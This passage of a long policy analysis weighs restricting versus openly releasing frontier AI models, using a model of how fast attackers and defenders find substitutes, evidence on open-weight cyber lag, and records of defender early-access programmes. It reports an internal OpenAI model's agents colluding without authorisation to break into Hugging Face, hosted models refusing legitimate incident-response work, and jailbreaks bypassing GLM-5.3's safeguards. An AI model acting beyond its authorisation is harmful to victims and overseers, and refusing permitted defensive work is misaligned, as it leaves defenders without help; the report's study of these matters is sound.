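| H = 10, B = 25 | 50% of each | Withhold (8 against 10) | Release (20.5 against 15) | Release (33 against 20) |

In the first case, the government makes a worse choice than the selfish coalition because the country gains 3 from the release while foreigners lose 20. In the second, it keeps a useful model from the world because most of the harm would fall at home. In the third, it decides well because its residents have the same share of the harm as of the benefit. Governments are therefore least reliable when the harm and the benefit fall in different countries.

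The June order is close to the second case, since it singled out foreigners, who could not vote against the people who issued it. Trump has been open about whose interests he considers. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he did not want to cooperate much further because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" People in a third country would gain from safer models in both countries, but neither government has to answer to them.

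Governments can also serve a few companies at others' expense. In August, the White House reviewed a framework for testing AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Critics warned that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). One of them wanted the work to go to an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The companies that helped review the framework can prepare for tests that small developers have not seen. Sceptics make the same complaint about industry standards, but a start-up can ignore a voluntary standard and may not be able to ignore the government's.

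A government's mistakes can also affect everyone at once. If one developer wrongly withholds a useful model, its customers can try another, but if a law wrongly blocks that kind of model, they have no legal alternative within the country. The June order was hard on Anthropic, the only company it named, but it did less damage than a general ban would have because customers could still use other companies' models.

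A government has authority over developers that never agreed to its rules. It can order them to stop, search their offices or fine them, while a coalition can't do any of this to non-members, however much it cares about outsiders. Citizens, in turn, can usually vote the government out, and people it harms can sometimes take it to court. The government's authority is valuable when officials give outsiders enough weight, but it makes things worse when they don't.

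Laws also have limited reach. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a large market can influence developers abroad. But the Act can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing weights elsewhere. Governments could agree on a treaty, which would take more people's interests into account, but they would face much the same problem as the companies, because countries that didn't sign could carry on and signatories might cheat.

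### Industry standards that become law

Companies can write a standard first and lawmakers can make it compulsory later. The White House accord allows for this, stating that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". By then, the companies would know which controls work, so lawmakers could avoid some of the mistakes they would make starting from nothing.

If Congress copied the four commitments into a statute, the rule would bind Microsoft, Amazon and any newcomer, and violators could face penalties. But the text would still be one that Zuckerberg drafted, and it would not cover release or access. Outsiders would benefit more if lawmakers reopened the terms before making them compulsory, heard from people such as hospital operators and open-model developers, and exempted companies whose models were too weak to be dangerous.

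California already combines self-regulation with legal enforcement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company still writes much of its own framework, so it can set easy rules, but the state can penalise it for breaking them. Publication also lets customers, researchers and rivals see which companies have promised least.

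In the United States, brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, publishes most proposed rule changes for comment and has to approve them. The industry contributes its knowledge, brokers can't avoid the rules by refusing to join, and investors have a chance to object.

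The standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has only some of these features. It would accredit auditors, perhaps including those the companies have just promised to hire, so the companies would have helped set up the body that decides who is fit to inspect them. No equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee it.

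## Whether holding back delays the people it is meant to delay

Neither a coalition nor a national law can stop a laboratory abroad from publishing a similar model. The earlier formula for outsiders' gain used fixed values for s and t, the shares of harmful and beneficial use that substitutes replace. In practice both shares start low and grow as substitutes appear, so the effect of a restriction depends on how long harmful and beneficial users each have to wait. Commey's mathematical model of that wait separates the facts that determine whether a developer should publish its weights, though it doesn't settle the question.

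### Three groups and four policies

Commey sorts potential users of a powerful model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, look for another route when a developer restricts a model. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy hosted access through an intermediary or use a foreign competitor. Opportunistic misusers won't go to that trouble, so their numbers depend on how easy it is to get a capable model. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, hospitals and other organisations that protect their own computer systems.

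Real attackers are hard to sort into neat groups. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An amateur with a year to work and a well-funded gang with little time differ on several of these, and a restriction may stop one but not the other. Zhang complains that developers often test models without stating which kind of attacker they have in mind, so it is hard to know which attackers a reassuring result covers.

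The developer in Commey's model chooses one of four policies:

1. Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model.
2. Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else can download the weights later.
3. Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once, after training the model to refuse harmful requests.
4. Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes them at once with few such refusals.

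Sophisticated adversaries can remove the refusals, so weights released with refusals are the same to them as minimally restricted weights. For the baseline, Commey chose illustrative numbers rather than estimating them from data. Refusals are assumed to deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Controlled access leaves only 4% of the misuse that minimally restricted weights would allow, but it has only 18% of open weights' reach among defenders.

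### Waiting for a substitute

In the model, the wait for a substitute is random and has the same chance of ending at every moment. The average wait in years is one divided by the yearly rate. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. A substitute only has to be good enough for the task, so one AI model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for running a whole attack.

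If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. A coalition can close only the routes that its own members provide. Suppose that weights coalition members would otherwise publish contribute 0.25 to the adversaries' total rate of 0.95. An agreement not to publish them would cut the rate to 0.70 and lengthen the average wait by about four and a half months.

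To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time that each has a substitute while the restriction lasts, giving later time less weight. With a discount rate (ρ) of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. Someone with permanent access from the start gets 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Someone who waits T years gets a fraction e^(−ρT) of that. For a group with rate λ, this fraction averages λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's expected access is:

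A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

For adversaries this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 discounted years, and for defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90. The value always rises with λ, so under a restriction adversaries get more access than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster.

The restriction still leaves adversaries worse off than immediate release, which would give both groups the full 2.86 discounted years. Adversaries lose 0.77 of those years and defenders lose 0.95, so the restriction delays both groups but delays defenders more.

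Commey also calculates how much capability release would add at a given date. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having found a substitute anyway, so release adds only 39% of the model's capability for them on average. It adds 50% for defenders, if the model is equally useful to both groups. In general, release adds e^(−λt) of the capability after t years.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Discounted years of access under restriction | Added by release after one year | After two years |
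|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 39% | 15% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic misusers with no substitute | 0 | Endless | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The result does not by itself favour release, because release gives the most to people who would never have found another route, and some of them are criminals (last row).

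The order of the other two groups can also change. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release would add 82% for adversaries after a year and only 22% for defenders. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, release can add more to their power if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, and release adds slightly more to adversaries' power even though they find substitutes at four times the rate.

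### When fast substitutes tip the balance

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a restriction prevents. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds the point at which this makes open release better than controlled access. Let D be how much worse release would be if adversaries could never find a substitute. Let G be the most that fast substitution could improve the case for release. If D is between 0 and G, release becomes the better policy once the adversaries' rate passes:

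λ* = ρD / (G − D)

Here are some invented values, with G at 10 and ρ at 0.35:

| How much worse release is without substitutes (D) | Threshold rate per year | Release is better if adversaries' average wait is under |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 6.7 years |
| 6 | 0.53 | 1.9 years |
| 9 | 3.15 | 4 months |
| 12 | None | Control is always better |
| −2 (release is already better) | None | Release is always better |

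The last two rows have no threshold because the decision depends on more than whether sophisticated adversaries can use a substitute. If release would attract enough opportunistic misusers or cause a large enough irreversible loss, control is better even when every state agency already has an equivalent model. Release is better even when adversaries have no substitute if open weights are useful enough to everyone else.

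"Criminals can get it elsewhere" is a good argument against a restriction only if the criminals who can get it elsewhere do most of the damage. Both sides of the public debate tend not to check whether they do.

### A simulation with invented inputs

The full version of the model compares all four policies and assumes that harm grows disproportionately as attackers pull ahead of defenders. With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067 in arbitrary units, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the model's two-year limit.

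Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across a chosen range for each, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of cases in which it is best | Same, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

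These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Controlled access gains 14 percentage points just because Commey considered more extreme values. Commey also fixes the order of the policies' everyday benefits, with open weights above controlled access, and calls this the most consequential assumption in the model's structure. In 118 of the 642 cases where the window came first, its lead was too small to mean much.

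The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries find substitutes slowly and in 12.9% when they find them fast. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a much bigger difference. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when there is little of it and in 38.2% when there is a lot. A coalition deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore work at least as hard to estimate how many opportunistic misusers it would keep out as to find out whether a foreign intelligence service already has something similar.

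### How far behind open models are

The newest evidence on substitutes comes mostly from tests of hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on whole attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

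The leading open-weight model in those tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the leap that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Open models have since made much of that leap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in December an open model from Moonshot AI matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

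Estimates for general ability vary more, from about two months to six. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
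| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

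The 64-day estimate may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which can make the models perform worse. Progress is also uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model at building software attacks but still far behind the American leaders.

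### Downloading a model and using it

The date on which a particular attacker or hospital can use a model may differ from its release date. Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Small hospitals and petty criminals don't have that hardware.

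Both can pay someone else to run the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic's fortune. The Fireworks figure includes non-Chinese models, but it is consistent with a request from nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies that the Trump administration leave Chinese models alone. Chinese models are already a workable substitute for many American businesses.

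They are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, but that model didn't get as far. Security researchers quickly worried that such low prices would attract less skilled attackers, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip also catch up with the best models within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

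In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build a serious attack on a popular web browser for about $1,000. They are experienced researchers, so a beginner with $1,000 might not manage the same. But an attacker no longer needs to steal anything or train a model, so some people in the opportunistic group can now do what Commey expects only of sophisticated adversaries.

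Refusals are unlikely to hold many of them back. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers published their results through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested earlier open models. Commey's assumption that refusals deter 62% of casual misuse could still be true of people who give up at the first refusal, but it looks too high for people who try again.

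Defenders use these substitutes as well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with hosted models. Those models refused because the records contained real attack code. Commey recounts that the American company's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and that running it on their own computers also kept the evidence away from any outside provider.

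### Whether a restriction slows the followers

Commey's rates describe how fast people find substitutes under a given restriction, and they stay constant whatever the rest of the industry does. Supporters of restriction could object that developers use the leading models to build those substitutes. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, as the White House official who accused Moonshot of copying Fable believes, limiting access to the best American models would also slow the development of Chinese models. Defenders and criminals who rely on the Chinese models would then both wait longer.

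Mythos Preview is a partial test, because from April only chosen firms could use it, which made it hard to distil. By late September, about five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". That lag is within AISI's usual range, so the restriction does not seem to have slowed the followers much. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, which needs no access to Mythos. Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, so the test doesn't show that distillation is unimportant.

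Chip controls might slow the followers more, but some chips still get through. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. The controls also can't recall weights that a Chinese developer has already trained and published.

Companies outside any American coalition sometimes hold back models too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested it, then published them under a permissive licence. It contrasts this temporary delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented the release as a service to open-source developers and small security teams that could not get Mythos.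 Z.ai's two-week delay was a small fraction of the lag.

### How a foreign release changes the calculation

Commey's model treats each group's wait as independent of the others', but a Chinese open-weight release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. Suppose such releases add 2 a year to the rate at which each group gains access, which on their own would mean an average wait of six months. The rate becomes 2.95 for adversaries and 2.70 for defenders. Adversaries can then expect 2.55 discounted years of access and defenders 2.53, so the adversaries' advantage shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.02. After one year, an American developer's release would add only 5% of the capability for adversaries and 7% for defenders.

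There is therefore less reason to worry that restriction favours adversaries, but also much less reason to restrict the model. Access would then depend less on who can find a substitute and more on who can use it. Commey tested this by assuming that everyone got the weights at the same time but some groups needed longer to use them. Immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

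Foreign releases matter even more for opportunistic misusers, because they have no substitute in Commey's model. Controlled access keeps nearly all of them out permanently there, which is a large part of its appeal when misuse is severe. But if a cheap and equally capable Chinese AI model appears after six months, that protection ends. At a discount rate of 0.35, six months of protection is worth about 16% as much as permanent protection.

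A coalition can partly address this by restricting each new model in turn. Criminals would eventually get every capability, but they would always be several months behind. The delay is useful if defenders get the new capabilities first, but it does little good if most defenders are waiting too.

### What a coalition without Chinese developers can delay

An agreement among American developers not to publish weights would currently delay almost nobody. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 on the scale that Raschka used, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anyone denied a model like Ergo could therefore download a better one. The losers would be people who can't use Chinese models, for example because a customer's security rules forbid them, and most of those people are not criminals. In the earlier formula, s would be close to 1 and t somewhat lower,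 so the restriction would probably leave outsiders worse off.

The agreement would matter more if an American developer were about to publish a model clearly better than the Chinese ones, because it could then delay misuse until a Chinese developer caught up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of four months in general ability in early 2026, and most estimates put the lag in hacking ability slightly higher.

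Limits on hosted access to the newest models can have a real effect for about as long as those models stay ahead of anything a person can download. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate. The protection ends sooner against an adversary that steals the weights, and later against a misuser who needs a model small enough to run at home. AISI warns that its July results do not carry over to other abilities, so a coalition worried about biological weapons can't assume the same lag.

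The delay from keeping findings secret is harder to judge. Nobody can download a secret finding, so it could stay secret even after other developers' models have caught up. But Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, which suggests that another developer could find them too once it had a comparable model. Raschka's figures start from the day a closed model became publicly available, but companies may have had models that good for some time before then, so a finding from an unreleased model could stay secret for longer than the published lags suggest.

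Slowing development differs from the other restraints because it shortens the coalition's lead over Chinese developers. If the coalition is five months ahead and Chinese developers keep their pace, a three-month pause leaves it two months ahead. The coalition's next model would arrive later, but the pause could not delay the most dangerous capability beyond the date when Chinese developers could build it on their own. If they depend on copying American models, the pause would slow them too and could last longer.

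Recruiting one or two Chinese companies would make little difference. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. If each had an independent 30% chance of publishing a model with some dangerous ability within a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 92%. If three of the seven joined the coalition and kept their word, the chance would still be 76%, and if six did, it would be 30%.

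## Who gets early access, and whether protection reaches everyone else

A few months' lead over downloadable models protects people only if someone uses the time to fix the software they depend on. In a defender-first window, the organisations the developer selects do that work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Firefox users could get the fixes in an ordinary update, without access to Mythos.

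Repairs to shared code can protect even more people. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, making a fake banking site look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, report it, and write and release a patch, and then users have to install the patch. The defenders chosen for early access don't control whether users do so. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, so a small water company that installs updates once a year may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

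### The chance of finishing first

Commey's model treats the window as a race. Selected defenders put protection in place at a yearly rate of m, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of a, and the developer publishes the model after T years. The window works only if the defenders finish before either of the other two events. Commey calculates the chance of that as:

m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T))

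The fraction m / (m + a) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if the developer never published the model. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before publication. The table applies the formula to several cases, starting with Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year.

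| Case | m | a | Length of window | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 9% |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 5 months | 55% |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | No end | 72% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 84% |
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

A two-week window, like the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, is too short for most repairs at these rates. But once a window has lasted a year, extending it forever adds only two percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 14. Developers that want to protect outsiders may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by agreeing to wait longer. Commey would tie the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of a date.

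The formula describes one typical defender, so it does not show how many people the repairs reach. Commey covers that separately, assuming that selected defenders have 48% of the reach that open weights would have. The model also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the chosen organisations, though leaks are a real possibility. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts how a group on Discord, a chat service, worked out the web address of a restricted Anthropic model using the company's naming conventions and a contractor's access.

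### Who got in

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own defenders, so their programmes are an example of parallel restraint. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April with eleven outside partners, all based in the United States. OpenAI was not one of them. The partners were four large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), three network and security companies (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco), the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

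OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was broader but had several levels of access. In April, the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who had to verify their identity. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI decided who got the less restricted model.

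OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early members, eight of which are banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners, so the two programmes together reached fewer organisations than the sum of their totals.

Both companies widened access over the year. OpenAI did so partly through Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders.

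| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Trusted Access for Cyber expands; GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users |
| June | About 150 more organisations; Fable 5 on general sale with risky cyber work blocked | Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers repair flaws |
| August | Large business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders |
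| September | Updated Fable and Mythos models, with fewer refusals | GPT-6 Astra for selected organisations, then paying customers; strongest hacking abilities still restricted |
| October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access | |

Anthropic's August change altered the kind of access on offer as well as increasing the numbers. A customer who scans code with Mythos 5 receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. A small organisation could benefit from a restricted model through a security product it already uses, although Anthropic still has to stop criminals from submitting other people's code.

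Anthropic never published Mythos or put it on general sale. Even a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted defenders and life scientists. The first early-access window effectively ended about five months after it began, when other developers produced comparable models.

### Who had to wait

The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, lists 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

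Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect outsiders because one repair can help all of a supplier's customers. But a hospital with its own unusual software gains little from repairs to other organisations' software. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, which probably favoured organisations that were already well protected.

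Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing then included roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of that number. Ten days later, the government's order against foreign customers showed that those outside the United States could lose access to a newer model overnight.

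Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for access, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support them. But other people's early access also gave these volunteers more work, because they had to deal with the flaws those people found. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

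### What defenders found and what they fixed

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic did not report how many of those the partners had fixed. It has published more about the open-source projects it scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard.

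| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so the first row is not an exact comparison. But the backlog of unpatched reports clearly grew, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, as maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched about 530 more flaws between the two dates.

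These totals imply that m is only roughly 0.4 a year, compared with 2.5 in Commey's baseline, because defenders patched 530 flaws in a little over five months from an average backlog of about 3,000. If adversaries needed five months on average to find a substitute (a = 2.4), defenders working at that rate would finish first only 14% of the time, however long the window lasted.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. It misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests if it includes minor or mistaken reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, at some maintainers' request, so some of the flaws may not be real. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only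 51.3% of them that way. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but a patch protects people only after they install it. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had presumably discovered at least some of those independently, and a criminal could have found them too while they waited in Anthropic's queue.

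Outsiders cannot easily check the totals. Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard, but Garrity could find only 202 in the detailed list. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the programme works.

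Businesses fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used an ordinary commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. The customers already controlled the code and could pay people to repair it, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers. Much of this work was limited by a shortage of people to make repairs rather than by a lack of access to the most powerful model.

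OpenAI's figures are larger and come from Codex Security, its tool that scans code and proposes repairs. By June, people had confirmed 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and the system had automatically marked another 500,000 as fixed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Neither figure measures how many repairs depended on early access through Trusted Access for Cyber, and an automatic mark is weaker evidence than a person's check.

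Patch the Planet is a better test of whether help reaches small maintainers. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits sent engineers to work with open-source projects, using OpenAI's models to find flaws and then helping to repair them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, the engineers worked with 19 projects, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports of problems. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that maintainers had already fixed 19 of the 51. One week of results from willing projects can't show what would happen across thousands, but these maintainers did get help with repairs, the step that was holding others back.

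### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the computer systems that run its service. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests of its models' hacking ability, for which it had reduced their safeguards. On 26 August, it published an investigation that found IM1, an internal-only research model, was mainly responsible. OpenAI's agents had worked together without authorisation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*.

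Hugging Face's staff needed to know which passwords and keys the attack had exposed and what traces it had left. The hosted models they tried first, whose providers Hugging Face did not name, refused to examine the evidence, so staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Hugging Face blamed the refusals on safeguards that mistook its evidence for an attempt to attack someone. The model that carried out the attack, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards.

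Commey warns against drawing too much from one incident. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the incident does not show how often hosted models refuse such work or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. It also does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates from the leading models.

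Trusted access can help with this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lets approved defenders analyse malware with fewer refusals, while still blocking activities such as stealing passwords. But a victim cannot wait for approval during an attack, so it would have to apply beforehand. Commey also suggests an emergency mode in which providers relax their safeguards for identified responders, keep secure records of the responders' actions and review them afterwards.

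Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run locally. If every developer kept its weights private, victims would lose the option of running a model locally. A coalition could preserve that option by licensing a model to hospitals and other critical defenders without publishing the weights. A small organisation would still need the computers and staff to run the model.

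### Credits and other promises

The day after OpenAI published its investigation, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The signatories asked AI companies, several of which had signed the letter, to provide access, money and training to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI did so on paper a week later, when it announced $1 billion in credits for defenders such as water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks. The credits would go to the United States first, and recipients would have six months to spend them, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. In April, Anthropic had already promised $100 million in credits for Glasswing and its participants, and in August it added $35 million for open-source security.

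These sums measure how much AI use the companies have offered, not how many people are safer. A credit can cover a scan, but not the wages of a local government technician who installs the patch. Anthropic's $35 million fund is at least meant for organisations that repair open-source software. In July, the US government also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check reports of flaws found with AI and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were repaired.

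### A secret with a known remedy

Nobody can patch an ordinary software flaw without knowing where it is, but people don't need the details of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December to start protecting themselves.

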